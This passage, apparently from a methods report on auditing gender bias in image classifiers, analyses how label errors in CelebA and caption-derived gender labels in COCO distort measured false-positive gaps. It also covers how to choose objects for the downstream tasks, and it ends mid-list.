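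*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025), which presents a method for training classifiers on biased labels, found that the errors for this attribute correlate with Smiling, Blurry and High Cheekbones, which also suggests that the errors follow a pattern.

*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of CelebA images have one or more wrong labels. Each image has 40 labels, so an error rate of just 1% per label would be enough to produce this result if errors were independent. The estimate is of little use to an auditor, who needs to know which labels are wrong, in which direction and for whom.

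### How label errors create a gap

If 200 of 1,000 women have some attribute and the labellers miss 20 of them, 180 women are labelled "true" and 820 "false". A perfect classifier predicts the attribute for all 200, so an auditor using these labels counts 20 false positives among the 820 women labelled "false", a rate of 2.4%. If the labels for men are all correct, the same classifier has a false positive rate of 0% on men. The auditor finds a gap of 2.4 percentage points, although the classifier made no mistakes and did not use gender.

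Now suppose that 200 of 1,000 men also have the attribute and the labellers miss 20 of them too. Both false positive rates are then 2.4%, and the gap disappears. But equal miss rates produce equal false positive rates only if the attribute is equally common in both groups. If just 50 of the men have it and the labellers again miss one in ten, the classifier gets five false positives among 955 labelled negatives, or 0.5%, and the gap is 1.9 percentage points.

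Label errors can hide part of a real gap even when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of women and 30% of men who lack the attribute, and correctly flags 90% of people who have it. If one in ten negative labels is wrong in each group, the measured false positive rates become 18% and 36%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18.

Label errors can have a large effect on measured error rates in CelebA. A perfect classifier's measured false positive rate equals the share of negative labels that are wrong, which is about 21% for Mouth Slightly Open and 0.4% for Eyeglasses. Label errors can therefore do little to create a gender gap in this rate for Eyeglasses.

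Missed labels could create a much larger apparent gender gap for earrings. Suppose that women wear 97% of the earrings the labellers missed, the same as their share of the labelled ones. Since about as many women as men have a "false" label, roughly 16% of those women would actually be wearing earrings, compared with 0.5% of the men. A classifier that found every earring would then appear to have a false positive rate about 15 points higher for women. Real classifiers learn from the same flawed labels and will reproduce some of the omissions, so the gap in an actual audit could be different.

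Comparing several pretrained models on the same test images removes part of the problem, because all of them are scored against the same wrong labels. But Wang and Russakovsky compare models by the ratio of their gaps, which label errors can still distort. If the errors add 5 points to real gaps of 10 and 5 points, the measured gaps are 15 and 10, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. The errors could make the choice of pretrained model seem less important than it is.

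Label errors alone could explain the 46-point gap for MoCo and eyebags only if nearly half of the men labelled as having no eyebags actually had them. Such errors could easily account for a few of those points, though, because this attribute did poorly in both consistency tests.

### Do the error rates differ by gender?

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Lu and Zhong report CelebA's error rates separately for women and men. For Mouth Slightly Open, anyone could calculate them by comparing the original and corrected labels within each gender. The correlation that Adriaensen and colleagues found gives some reason to expect the rates to differ. Women make up 65% of the smiling faces but 58% of all faces, so errors that depend on smiling would affect women and men at different rates, even if the labellers paid no attention to gender.

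Research on emotion labels offers indirect evidence. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) argues that annotators label the same expression differently on women and men. It cites psychological studies in which people recognised happiness more quickly and accurately on female faces and anger on male ones. The paper uses action units, which code the movements of facial muscles, to determine whether two expressions are the same.

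*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) compared annotators' answers with the emotions that writers had named in their own texts. Five annotators guessed the missing emotion word in each of 1,001 sentences. They were wrong 27.8% of the time when the writer was a man and 23.6% when the writer was a woman, a statistically significant difference.

Neither study tested CelebA's labels, and the second did not involve faces. They make a gender difference plausible for Smiling, but they provide little evidence about eyeglasses or hair colour.

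Label errors can affect groups unequally even when they are equally common in each. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, flipped randomly chosen labels in tabular and text datasets. In every dataset, flipping test labels changed the calibration error (how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies) by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. Flipping 5% of training labels was enough to change the smallest group's results significantly. CelebA has many women and many men, but few examples of some combinations, such as men with earrings.

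### Corrected labels

Wu and colleagues released corrected labels for Mouth Slightly Open, which Adriaensen and colleagues used in 2025. Adriaensen and colleagues finetuned one classifier on the corrected labels and another on the original ones, then tested both against the corrected labels. The classifier finetuned on the corrected labels had an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed attributes and false alarms) about 10% higher. There appears to be no comparable release for the other ten downstream tasks.

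The amount of work involved may explain why. Wu and colleagues first wrote a detailed definition, under which a mouth counts as open if a straw or cigarette parts the lips. They labelled the original test set by hand and trained several classifiers on random subsets of it. When the classifiers agreed on unchecked images and a manual audit of such images found few errors, they accepted the classifiers' labels. They labelled other images by hand and repeated the process until the estimated error rate was below 5%. They examined 60,858 images for this one attribute, marked 797 as not showing the mouth clearly enough to judge, and dropped 166 as unusable.

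The corrected set improves on the original but isn't a neutral standard. It has about 30,000 more images labelled "true", whereas the error rates from the audit imply a net rise of about 20,000. The broader definition and mistakes by the classifiers that helped with the cleaning may each account for some of the difference.

Replacing only the test labels also changes what an audit measures. Wu and colleagues call this partial cleaning counterproductive, because accuracy drops sharply when the training and test labels follow different rules. The drop is still informative for an auditor. If a bias gap appears only with corrected test labels, it may come from the finetuning labels rather than the pretrained model, so it would be sensible to report the gap with both the original and corrected test labels.

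Most researchers keep the original labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses Blond Hair to test whether models rely on gender, though it acknowledges that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and partly inaccurate. Blond Hair scores well on duplicates, but Lu and Zhong's reviewers agreed with the AI model in 116 of the 130 cases where its label differed from CelebA's. The original labellers may have distinguished blond from brown differently than the reviewers did.

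An auditor can also use a dataset with better documentation. For *Face4FairShifts* (2025), 66 paid annotators received training on the labelling guidelines, and a team of five checked random samples of their work. However, the results would not be directly comparable with those of earlier CelebA audits.

### Checks an auditor can afford

Auditors do not need to clean all 202,599 CelebA images. Wang and Russakovsky finetuned on 1,024 at a time, so one person could relabel the whole set for one attribute. Commercial labelling prices that Lu and Zhong collected in 2024 ranged from $530 to $2,420 for 40,000 labels. At those rates, collecting 11 labels for each of 1,024 images would cost about $150 to $680.

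Test sets are larger, but checking one attribute by hand in a few thousand images is realistic. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for finding the features that distinguish two image sets, describes such a check on FFHQ, another face dataset. The eyewear labels came from commercial software. A manual review of all 3,437 target images in the validation set led to 125 corrections, or 3.6%. Some of the faces labelled as wearing sunglasses had only face paint or the shadow of a hat brim.

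The most useful images to relabel are the apparent false positives, since they determine the bias score. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are labelled as having no eyebags, and the classifier flags 100 of the women and 300 of the men, a gap of 20 points. Relabelling shows that 10% of the flagged women and 40% of the flagged men do have eyebags. This leaves 90 false positives among 990 women (9.1%) and 180 among 880 men (20.5%), so almost half of the gap came from labelling errors.

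A few hundred images are enough for a rough estimate of how often the labels are wrong. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that, with 184 faces that truly have the attribute, an auditor can estimate what share the labellers missed, to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The same formula applies to the share of apparent false positives that are really label errors, with 184 images from each gender. To get within five points, the auditor would need about 740.

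The relabellers should have a written definition of the attribute and the option to answer "cannot tell", and they should not see the classifier's output or the original labels. The auditor should mix the flagged images with others so that the relabellers cannot guess which labels are in doubt. Relabellers who can tell a person's gender may apply the same double standard as the original labellers. For some attributes, the auditor can reduce this risk by showing only the relevant part of the face, such as the area around the eyes, which hides most signs of gender.

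Relabelling only apparent false positives can never raise an error rate, so auditors should check some "true" labels as well. If a labeller wrongly marked a man as grey-haired and the classifier agreed, the audit counts a correct answer where it should count a false positive. There could be many such cases, since 17% of the "true" labels for Gray Hair are wrong.

Software can find labelling errors faster, but it also introduces bias. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) ranks images by how strongly a classifier's predictions conflict with their labels. In a test on five CelebA attributes, 67 of the 100 highest-ranked images were mislabelled, compared with 15 of 100 chosen at random. The ranking is a good way to find labels to correct, but only the random sample can be used to estimate how common errors are. A classifier that relies on gender would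 also rank labels that go against the usual pattern as more suspicious, such as those of men with earrings.

Relabelling with an AI model has the same weakness. Lu and Zhong's model produced all 40,000 labels for only about $4 of computing, and current models are much more capable. However, an auditor would first have to check that the model makes equally few mistakes on women and men.

A second set of human labels already exists for a few attributes. CelebA-Dialog, which *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) uses to study bias in models that combine images and text, rates CelebA faces from 0 to 5 on Bangs, Smiling, Eyeglasses, beard and age. An auditor could recompute the score for Smiling without the faces rated in the middle of the scale. If the gap between women and men shrinks a lot, much of it came from half-smiles that the original labellers had to label yes or no.

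## Getting gender labels from COCO captions

Because COCO has no gender labels, Wang and Russakovsky derived them from the captions. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, call this the standard practice in work on reducing bias. It takes almost no effort because the captions already exist. The resulting labels are rarely the opposite of the person's gender, but many are for images that do not clearly show one woman or one man.

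### The rule

Jieyu Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the rule in a study of how image models exaggerate the links between gender and objects or activities. It works as follows:

1. Search an image's five captions for the words "man" and "woman".
2. If at least one caption contains "man" and none contains "woman", label the image as a man.
3. If at least one caption contains "woman" and none contains "man", label it as a woman.
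4. If both words appear, discard the image.
5. If neither appears, leave the image without a gender label.

One caption that mentions a gender is enough to label an image, as long as no other caption contradicts it. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) includes the captions for a blurry picture of someone doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. Three writers wrote "man" and two wrote "person", so the image counts as a man. For a picture of a snowboarder, two writers wrote "woman", one "man", one "guy" and one "snowboarder", so the auditor discards the image because the captions conflict.

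The search has to match whole words. Because "woman" contains "man", a simple text search would find both words in every caption about a woman, and the auditor would end up with no images of women.

The label applies to the whole image, not to a particular person. If all five caption writers describe a waiter in a restaurant and ignore the women at the tables behind him, the image is still labeled "man".

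Wang and Russakovsky cite this rule and a later study as precedents. They do not state in their paper which words they searched for or how many captions had to contain one, so another team working only from the paper could form somewhat different groups.

### Longer word lists and stricter thresholds

The original rule omits "lady", "girl", "boy" and every plural. Meister and colleagues search for eight words per gender, including these. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) search for 14 in *Balancing the Picture*, adding family words such as "husband" and "daughter" and pronouns such as "he" and "her". The list in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) is longer still, with 31 masculine words, including "policeman", "groom" and "emperor".

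A longer word list adds some images and removes others. If one caption for an image contains "woman" and another contains "boy", the original rule labels the image as a woman, but under the longer lists the auditor discards it. If the list includes pronouns, a caption about an elephant and "her" calf could put an image without any people in the group Women, unless the auditor also checks that COCO marks a person in it.

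Auditors can also require more than one caption to mention gender. Meister and colleagues require two of the five. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tried several thresholds and treated images below the threshold as gender-neutral. They reason that the number of captions with a gendered word roughly indicates how apparent the person's gender is. This is only a rough guide because someone who writes "person" may be unable to tell the gender or may prefer the word.

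The threshold also changes the balance between women and men. Bhargava counted COCO training images in which every caption describes a single person and no two captions conflict:

| | All five captions gendered | Four gendered, one neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 5,058 | 3,199 |
| Women | 3,012 | 1,345 |

Among these images, 39% of those showing men have one neutral caption, compared with 31% of those showing women, so caption writers are more likely to call a man a "person". Requiring four gendered captions produces a sample that is 65% men, while requiring all five produces one that is 63% men. This small difference comes from how people write captions, not from who is in the pictures.

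Another option is to keep only images of one person. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2021) did this with COCO. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* does something similar for a dataset with two captions per image. It rejects any image whose captions contain plural or collective nouns from a list, and keeps the rest only if both captions indicate the same gender.

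### Comparing the labels with human judgements

Dora Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky ran the main check of caption-derived labels in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021). They started with the 40,504 images in COCO's 2014 validation set and selected every person whose bounding box covered at least 5,500 pixels (about 74 by 74), because they thought anyone who appeared smaller was too hard to judge. This left 28,315 people in 15,762 images.

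Three crowd workers judged each person's gender expression, choosing male, female or "unsure". The image they saw had a box around that person. To screen the workers, the researchers mixed five images with known answers into each batch of 50. The researchers used the majority answer for each person, and recorded "no consensus" if there was no majority or workers gave contradictory genders.

The workers labeled 47.4% of the people male and 23.7% female. They labeled 26.6% "unsure", even though the researchers had removed the smallest figures, and reached no consensus on 2.2%. Contradictory answers were most common for children, people with hidden faces and people who did not fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Of the workers, 63% were men, but this probably made little difference, since workers of different genders disagreed about as often as workers of the same gender.

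The researchers labelled an image with the gender of the largest person in it, assuming that captions mostly describe that person. If the second-largest person was of the other gender and more than half as large, they labelled the image "both". This gave 10,780 images a single gender label.

They then compared these labels with 5,413 labels from the 2017 rule:

| Human label compared with caption label | Share | Images (approximate) |
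|---|---|---|
| Same gender | 66.3% | 3,590 |
| Opposite gender | 1.4% | 75 |
| No single reliable gender | 32.3% | 1,750 |

When both methods give a single gender, they agree in about 98% of cases (66.3 ÷ (66.3 + 1.4)), so opposite labels are a minor problem. About 23 times as many images should not have a single gender label, for instance because the person is tiny or because a man and a woman are both prominent.

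The 98% may be slightly too high, because crowd workers and caption writers looked at the same pictures and could make the same mistakes. For example, both groups might assume that a surfer in a wetsuit is a man, and they would then agree even if the surfer is a woman. The "unsure" option should have limited this, because it prompted crowd workers to admit doubt, while caption writers had no such prompt.

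Stricter rules give more accurate labels. Meister and colleagues report that labels from two captions and the longer word list match the human labels 85.4% of the time, and conclude that the remaining noise does not significantly affect their results. But they were training models to tell images of men from images of women, and the best models did this very well. Label errors matter more in an audit that looks for a gap of a few percentage points.

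Tang and colleagues' restriction to one person helps even more. They had three people check 400 of their labels, 200 for each gender, and found that 92% of the "women" labels and 95% of the "men" labels were correct. Most of the errors were images where nobody could tell the gender. With samples this small, the three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Which images get a label

The captions gave the correct gender for only 3,591 of the 10,780 images that the crowd workers could label, or about a third. Auditors who relied on captions would therefore lose most of the usable data.

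However, the true coverage is probably higher. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) follows the 2017 setup and has 22,826 labelled images for training, 5,367 for validation and 5,473 for testing. Since COCO's test captions are private, the validation and test sets presumably both come from COCO's validation images. Together they make up 27% of those images, close to the 28% of COCO's training images that have a label. But the 5,413 labels in the 2021 comparison cover only 13% of the validation images. Dora Zhao and colleagues may have compared their labels with a file that covered half of the validation images. If so, the captions correctly label about two thirds of the images that people can label. This would not affect the 98% agreement, which depends only on images with both kinds of label.

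Smith and colleagues' rule labelled 30,541 of the 118,287 images in the COCO 2017 training set as male and 11,781 as female, and left 75,965 (64.2%) undefined. The undefined share is high partly because many COCO images show no people, or only tiny ones. In the 2014 validation set, 61% of the images had nobody large enough for the crowd workers to judge. Smith and colleagues expect their labels to be precise but incomplete, since the search misses misspellings and rare words.

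The men's share of the labelled images varies with the rule:

| Source | Rule | Men's share |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | One mention of "man" or "woman" | about 75% |
| Smith and colleagues | One mention, 14 words per gender | 72% |
| Meister and colleagues | Two captions, eight words per gender | 69% |
| Dora Zhao and colleagues | Crowd workers' labels | 69% |
| Bhargava | One person, most captions agree | 67% |

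These samples come from different parts of COCO, so the rule may not explain all of the variation. The choice of rule still affects how an auditor reads a correlation level. An object that is equally common with women and men would have a level of 25% in the first row and 31% in the third. An object at 28% would therefore look slightly more common with women in the first row and with men in the third. Wang and Russakovsky avoided this problem in their COCO experiments by using equal numbers of images of women and men.

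### Why caption writers name a gender they cannot see

COCO's instructions let caption writers choose whether to mention gender, and most people would find "a man is surfing" more natural than "a person is surfing". Burns and colleagues counted more than 200,000 words for people in the training captions, and over half were gendered. They observed that writers specify a gender even when the image doesn't show it, for example by calling a snowboarder a man when clothing hides any sign of gender.

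Bhargava collected several such cases. Three of five writers called a distant surfer on a river a man, and three did the same for the motorcyclist. Three called a figure asleep under a blanket a "woman" or "girl", and the other two wrote "child". Three called someone sitting under a red umbrella by the water a woman. In Bhargava's view, nothing in these pictures reveals the person's gender, so the writers must have guessed it from the activity, the objects or the setting.

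Requiring two captions to agree would not remove any of these labels, because three writers made the same guess each time. A higher threshold removes labels when writers guess differently, but it removes few that come from a stereotype they share.

These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such guesses are. Bhargava had the impression that writers guess "man" more often than "woman", but could not count the cases without knowing which images lack visible signs of gender. The crowd workers' "unsure" answers now make such a count possible.

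Conflicts between captions are easier to count. Bhargava found 615 training images in which every caption describes one person but the writers disagree about the gender. In 77 of them, four writers chose a female word and one chose a male word. The reverse happened in 47, although COCO has many more images of men. If the majority was right, one writer mistook a woman for a man in about 2.5% of the images where all five used a gendered word and at least four chose a female one. The equivalent rate for men mistaken for women is 0.9%.

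The rule removes these images, so it removes a larger share of the women. The removed women may often be in settings that people associate with men. One of Bhargava's examples is a woman in a wetsuit carrying a surfboard, whom two writers called a man. Without such images, the women who remain appear in slightly more stereotypical settings than the women in COCO as a whole, and gender becomes easier to predict from the scene. This effect is probably small, though, because there were only 615 conflicts in the count.

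The 2021 study suggests giving caption writers explicit instructions, such as not to label gender. This would make future captions fairer, but researchers could no longer get gender labels from them.

### How wrong labels change the bias score

Suppose a classifier wrongly reports a chair in 10% of the images of women without one and in 20% of the images of men without one. The true difference is 10 percentage points. Now suppose that 2% of the images in each labelled group actually show the other gender, and that these errors are random. The measured rates are:

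- Women: 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 20% = 10.2%
- Men: 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 10% = 19.8%

The difference shrinks to 9.6 points, or by 4%. In general, if a share *a* of the group Women are men and a share *b* of the group Men are women, then:

measured difference = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true difference

Wrong labels shrink the measured difference more when the groups are unequal in size. If 2% of 1,000 women and 2% of 3,000 men get the wrong label, the group Women contains 980 women and 60 men, so 5.8% of it is wrong, compared with 0.7% of the group Men. The measured difference then shrinks by 6.4%. Random errors at this rate still cannot create a difference where none exists or hide a large one.

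Images without one reliable gender have a larger effect. Suppose they make up a third of each group, roughly as in the 2021 comparison, and the classifier's error rate on them does not depend on their label. A 10-point difference in error rate between the groups on the clear images then shrinks to 6.7 points over the whole sample. An auditor could conclude that COCO classifiers are less biased than CelebA classifiers even though part of the measured difference comes from the labels.

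The score can move in either direction if the labelling errors are linked to the classifier's errors. The false positive rate uses only images without the object, so the object itself can't mislead the caption writers there, but its usual surroundings can. For example, in an audit of dining tables, the classifier might tend to detect tables in kitchens that have none, and caption writers might tend to call an indistinct person in a kitchen a woman.

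Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men appear in images without a dining table, and the classifier wrongly flags a dining table in 100 images from each group, so there is no gender gap. If caption writers label 20 of the men as women, and all 20 are in kitchen images that the classifier flagged, the group Women has 120 false positives among 1,020 images (11.8%) and the group Men has 80 among 980 (8.2%). The auditor measures a gap of 3.6 percentage points, although the classifier's true false positive rate is the same for both groups and only 1% of the labels are wrong.

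The same kind of error can also hide a gap. If the classifier flags 100 of the women and 60 of the men, the true difference is 4 points. But if writers label 20 of the flagged women as men, the measured rates become 8.2% for women and 7.8% for men.

These examples assume the worst case, in which every mislabelled image is also a false positive. But the gaps in COCO are small enough for a weaker link between mislabelling and false positives to matter. Two of the models that Wang and Russakovsky finetuned to recognise chairs had gaps of 1.5 and 2.4 points. The images without one reliable gender are a greater concern here than the 1.4% with the opposite gender, because there are many more of them and the caption writers' choice of word may often depend on the scene.

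Wrong labels affect the finetuning data less. The classifier isn't given the gender labels, which only determine how many images of women and men with the object go into the training set. If an auditor aims for a correlation level of 20% and a random 2% of the labels in each group are wrong, the actual level is 21.2%.

### Other sources of gender labels

The simplest improvement is to use the labels released for research with the 2021 study. *BioPro* (2025), a method for reducing gender bias in models that combine images and text, tests captioning on the 10,780 images with one gender and on another 3,410 labelled "unsure". The "unsure" images are useful because captions cannot reliably identify people whose gender is not visible. However, the labels cover only COCO's validation images, so they can replace the caption-derived labels in testing but not in finetuning.

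New crowd labels for a finetuning set would be inexpensive. Wang and Russakovsky used 5,000 COCO images at a time. Having three workers label one person in each image would take about 42 hours of work, assuming ten seconds per answer. At the $10 an hour that the 2021 study paid, that is about $420 before platform fees.

Other datasets come with human labels for perceived gender. More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP), which Schumann and colleagues released in 2021, covers 100,000 pictures from the Open Images collection. Its annotators could mark a person's gender presentation as unknown. Meister and colleagues used it to check whether their COCO findings held elsewhere. Wang and Russakovsky considered it for pretraining a model on gender but found the labelled subset too small. PHASE, by Garcia and colleagues (2023), provides similar labels for people in about 19,000 web images from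 Google's Conceptual Captions. Those images have captions but no object labels, so an auditor would have to add them.

Software can now do much of this work. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used three models to label the perceived gender of people in a huge collection of web images. It reports that modern models' labels match human ratings almost perfectly, but become unreliable when the person's bounding box is less than 30 pixels on a side. A model given the whole picture could infer gender from the setting, as caption writers do.

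*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) deals with this problem by cutting people out of COCO images and pasting them onto a plain grey background before a model labels them. The model can't rely on a kitchen or a wave, but it can still use clothing and hair. The method skips anyone whose bounding box is smaller than 112 by 112 pixels. This minimum is more than twice the area the 2021 study required, so the method covers fewer people.

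None of these methods uses what the people in the pictures report about themselves. By contrast, Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, 2025) contains about 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 paid participants, who consented to this use and reported their own pronouns. Consent and self-reporting make such data expensive to collect, which is one reason FHIBE is so small. It is also a poor fit for an audit of household objects, because it was designed for tasks such as detecting faces and estimating poses.

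| Source | Coverage | Cost to the auditor | What the label means |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | Training and validation images whose captions name one gender | Almost none | At least one writer, or a set number, used a gendered word |
| 2021 crowd labels | 10,780 COCO validation images | None | Workers perceived the main person as male or female |
| New crowd labels | Any images the auditor chooses | Hundreds of dollars for 5,000 images | The same |
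| MIAP | 100,000 Open Images pictures | None, but a different dataset | Annotators' perception of gender presentation |
| PHASE | About 19,000 web images | Object labels | Annotators' perception of gender |
| Vision-language model | Any images with large enough people | Computing and a human check | A model's prediction of perceived gender |
| FHIBE | About 10,000 images | Object labels | Pronouns that participants reported |

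Self-reported pronouns would let an auditor check how well a classifier works for people whom strangers misgender. Perceived gender is still the better label for the narrower question of whether the classifier relies on visual signs of gender.

For an audit of COCO objects, the best compromise is probably to finetune on images of one person with caption-derived labels, and to test on the validation images that have crowd labels. The auditor can then compute the gender gap in false positive rates on the same test images with each set of labels. If the two results differ by as much as the gap itself, the audit has not established a gender gap for that object.

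## Choosing objects in COCO

Once the images have gender labels, the auditor must choose which COCO objects to use as downstream tasks. Wang and Russakovsky used dining table and chair, the two objects that appear most often with both women and men. Their supplement adds the next two, handbag and cup. They chose common objects because most COCO images lack any given object, and they needed enough positive images (images with the object) of each gender to control the correlation level.

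Choosing the most common objects overall would have given a different list. Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogues image datasets, lists COCO's most common categories as person, chair, car, dining table, cup, bottle, bowl and handbag, in that order. Cars, bottles and bowls rank above handbags, but none of them were among the final four objects. Presumably many of them appear in pictures without people, or mostly with one gender, whereas handbags usually appear near their owners.

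### How many images each setting needs

A set of 1,000 positive images at a correlation level of 80% needs 800 images with women and 200 with men. At 20%, the numbers are reversed. Wang and Russakovsky varied the correlation level in the finetuning data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. At the two extremes, all 1,000 images must show people of the same gender.

If COCO has *W* images of women with the object and *M* of men, the largest possible number of positive images at correlation level *c* is the smaller of *W* ÷ *c* and *M* ÷ (1 − *c*). Three invented objects show how this works:

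| Object | With women | With men | Most positives at 20% | Most positives at 80% | Most at every setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Heavily skewed | 100 | 900 | 500 | 125 | 100 |
| Rare | 100 | 100 | 125 | 125 | 100 |

The skewed object has five times as many images as the rare one, but at 80% each can supply only 125. The last column matters most because the number of positive images should stay the same across settings. Otherwise, a classifier might do better at one setting just because it saw more examples. That column gives the smaller of *W* and *M*, so it makes sense to rank objects by how often they appear with both genders.

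COCO has fewer images of women than of men, so images of women run out first. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, a study of how models exaggerate links between gender and combinations of objects, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) had 18,177 COCO training images with gender labels derived from captions. Only 30.9%, about 5,600, showed women. A gender-balanced sample of 5,000 uses 2,500 of these. To reach 1,000 positive images at the 100% setting, the object would have to appear in 18% of all the images of women, and the auditor would still need others for testing. Wang and Russakovsky do not report how many of their 5,000 images contained the object, so they may have needed fewer than 1,000.

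An auditor who is short of images can give the existing ones more weight. Wang and Russakovsky tried this with eyebags in CelebA, raising the correlation level from 20% to 40%. The error gap for MoCo fell from 46 percentage points to 5 with newly sampled portraits, but only from 45 to 17 with reweighting. Reweighting would probably work even less well for a rare object, because counting 100 images of women with surfboards eight times adds no new examples, and the classifier may memorise the images.

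### A correlation set by the researchers

Wang and Russakovsky use samples with equal numbers of women and men, and set the share of images showing women to 80% for images with a dining table and 20% for images with a chair. When they describe chairs as "correlated with men", they mean in these samples, not in COCO. If 1,000 of the 5,000 images in a sample contain a dining table, the 80% setting puts one in the images of 32% of the women and 8% of the men.

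This is a strong skew by COCO's standards. Tang and colleagues report that 90% of surfboard images show only men, but they also count three men for every woman in the dataset. If 3,000 images of men and 1,000 of women included 90 men and 10 women with surfboards, 3% of the men and 1% of the women would have one. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, the correlation level would then be 25%. If men instead made up 69% of the dataset, as Meister and colleagues found, it would be 20%. The experiment therefore skewed chairs toward men about as strongly as surfboards are skewed in COCO, or slightly more.

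Most objects are much less skewed. Across all 80 categories, Tang and colleagues found that men's share of the images averages 65%, and that about 90% of objects appear more often with men. Much of this reflects the larger number of men. With three men for every woman, an object at the 65% average would lean towards women in a balanced sample, with a correlation level of about 62%.

The audit finetunes every pretrained model on data with the same skew, so the auditor can compare how strongly that skew affects the finished classifiers. The result does not estimate the bias a developer would get by finetuning on ordinary COCO images, which for chairs could be smaller or even run in the other direction. Estimating that bias would require a random sample that keeps COCO's own proportions.

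Testing on COCO's own proportions can hide a model's reliance on context, because a model that guesses "man" whenever it detects a surfboard is usually right on those images. Tang and colleagues tested captioning models on the usual test images and on a set in which objects appeared about equally often with women and men. The average rate of wrong gender words rose from about 8% on the usual images to 12% on the balanced set.

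In the test data, dining table always leaned towards women and chair always leaned towards men, so any difference between their results could come from the object or from the direction of the skew. Running each object at both 20% and 80% would separate these explanations, and both objects should have enough images for it.

### What frequent objects leave out

Choosing by frequency favours ordinary furniture and tableware, which few people associate with either gender. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people in the United States which COCO objects Americans stereotypically link to women or men. Each participant judged only some of the objects:

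| Object | Linked to women | Linked to men |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Cup | 1 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Dining table | 5 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Handbag | 21 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Hair drier | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Oven | 12 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Tie | 0 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Surfboard | 0 of 21 | 5 of 21 |

More respondents saw a stereotype for handbag than for any other object, so the supplement includes one strongly stereotyped task, while the main experiment has none. More than half of the respondents saw a stereotype for only 13 of the 80 objects, and nobody saw one for 18.

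COCO's surfboard images are overwhelmingly of men, but only about a quarter of respondents saw a stereotype. An auditor who wants to test heavily skewed objects will therefore need a different list from one who wants to test stereotyped objects.

The choice of objects also affects how much people mind the errors. In a second experiment, Wang, Bai and colleagues asked 100 participants to rate, from 0 to 9, how personally harmful they would find various false positives. Some matched a stereotype, such as an oven reported in pictures of women, and others were neutral, such as a cup reported in pictures of men. Women rated the stereotypical errors 1.06 points more harmful than the neutral ones, while men's ratings showed no clear difference. The experiment thus used cup, which Wang and Russakovsky set to lean towards men, as an example of an error expected to bother people little.

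In a further experiment with 300 people and a larger set of objects, participants found errors about things people wear more upsetting when the errors went against the stereotype, as when a system reports lipstick on a man. The effect was stronger among men. Wang, Bai and colleagues suspect this partly reflects anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and argue that designers should give such reactions less weight. They also found no measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour among 600 people who saw pages of faulty search results, though a single short exposure is a weak test of such effects.

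It is largely true that scores for rare or heavily skewed objects would be too noisy to use. There are plenty of images without surfboards in which to count false positives, but the classifier has few surfboards to learn from. Another problem is that Wang and Russakovsky set each classifier's threshold so that it flags the same share of images as truly contain the object. If 50 of 5,000 test images contain a surfboard, the classifier flags 50. Even if every flag were wrong and on an image of a man, only about 2% of the men without surfboards would be affected, so the gap between men and women could not exceed about two percentage points.

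A realistic gap would be much smaller. If 20 of the 50 flags were wrong, 14 on men and 6 on women, the gap would be about 0.3 points. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

So there was good reason to leave such objects out of an experiment with 11 correlation levels, but an audit need not exclude them. An auditor could test them at one feasible level and report wide error margins, or combine surfboards, skateboards and snowboards into one task. The gender labels would also need extra checking because there are so few images of women.

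### Rules that admit more objects

Auditors who test models without finetuning them can include far more objects because they don't have to build a training set at each correlation level. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues did this in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023). They tested CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and two models built on it. They used Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 images with detailed object labels, and kept every object that appeared in at least 50 images for each gender. This left 408 objects in 25,215 images.

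Fifty images per gender is a low minimum. If a model misses an object 20% of the time, the difference in miss rate between women and men has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 images per gender, it would be 3.5 points. Hall and colleagues used average precision instead of miss rate, so their exact margins differ, but the objects near the cutoff must have noisy scores. And if none of the 408 objects had a real difference, about 20 would still show a "significant" one by chance at the 5% level.

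They checked their findings on 76 COCO objects. CLIP's average precision differed by more than five points in the same direction in both datasets for 20 objects. The same was true for 15 objects with Detic, the object detector built on CLIP. This is some evidence that the differences are real. But they required at least 100 images of each object in COCO's training set and ran the test on the validation set, which is about 4% as large. An object that barely qualified would have had only about four test images.

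Their results also show why an auditor should report each object separately. The average over all objects looked similar for women and men, but individual objects had large gaps in both directions.

Several other rules are in use:

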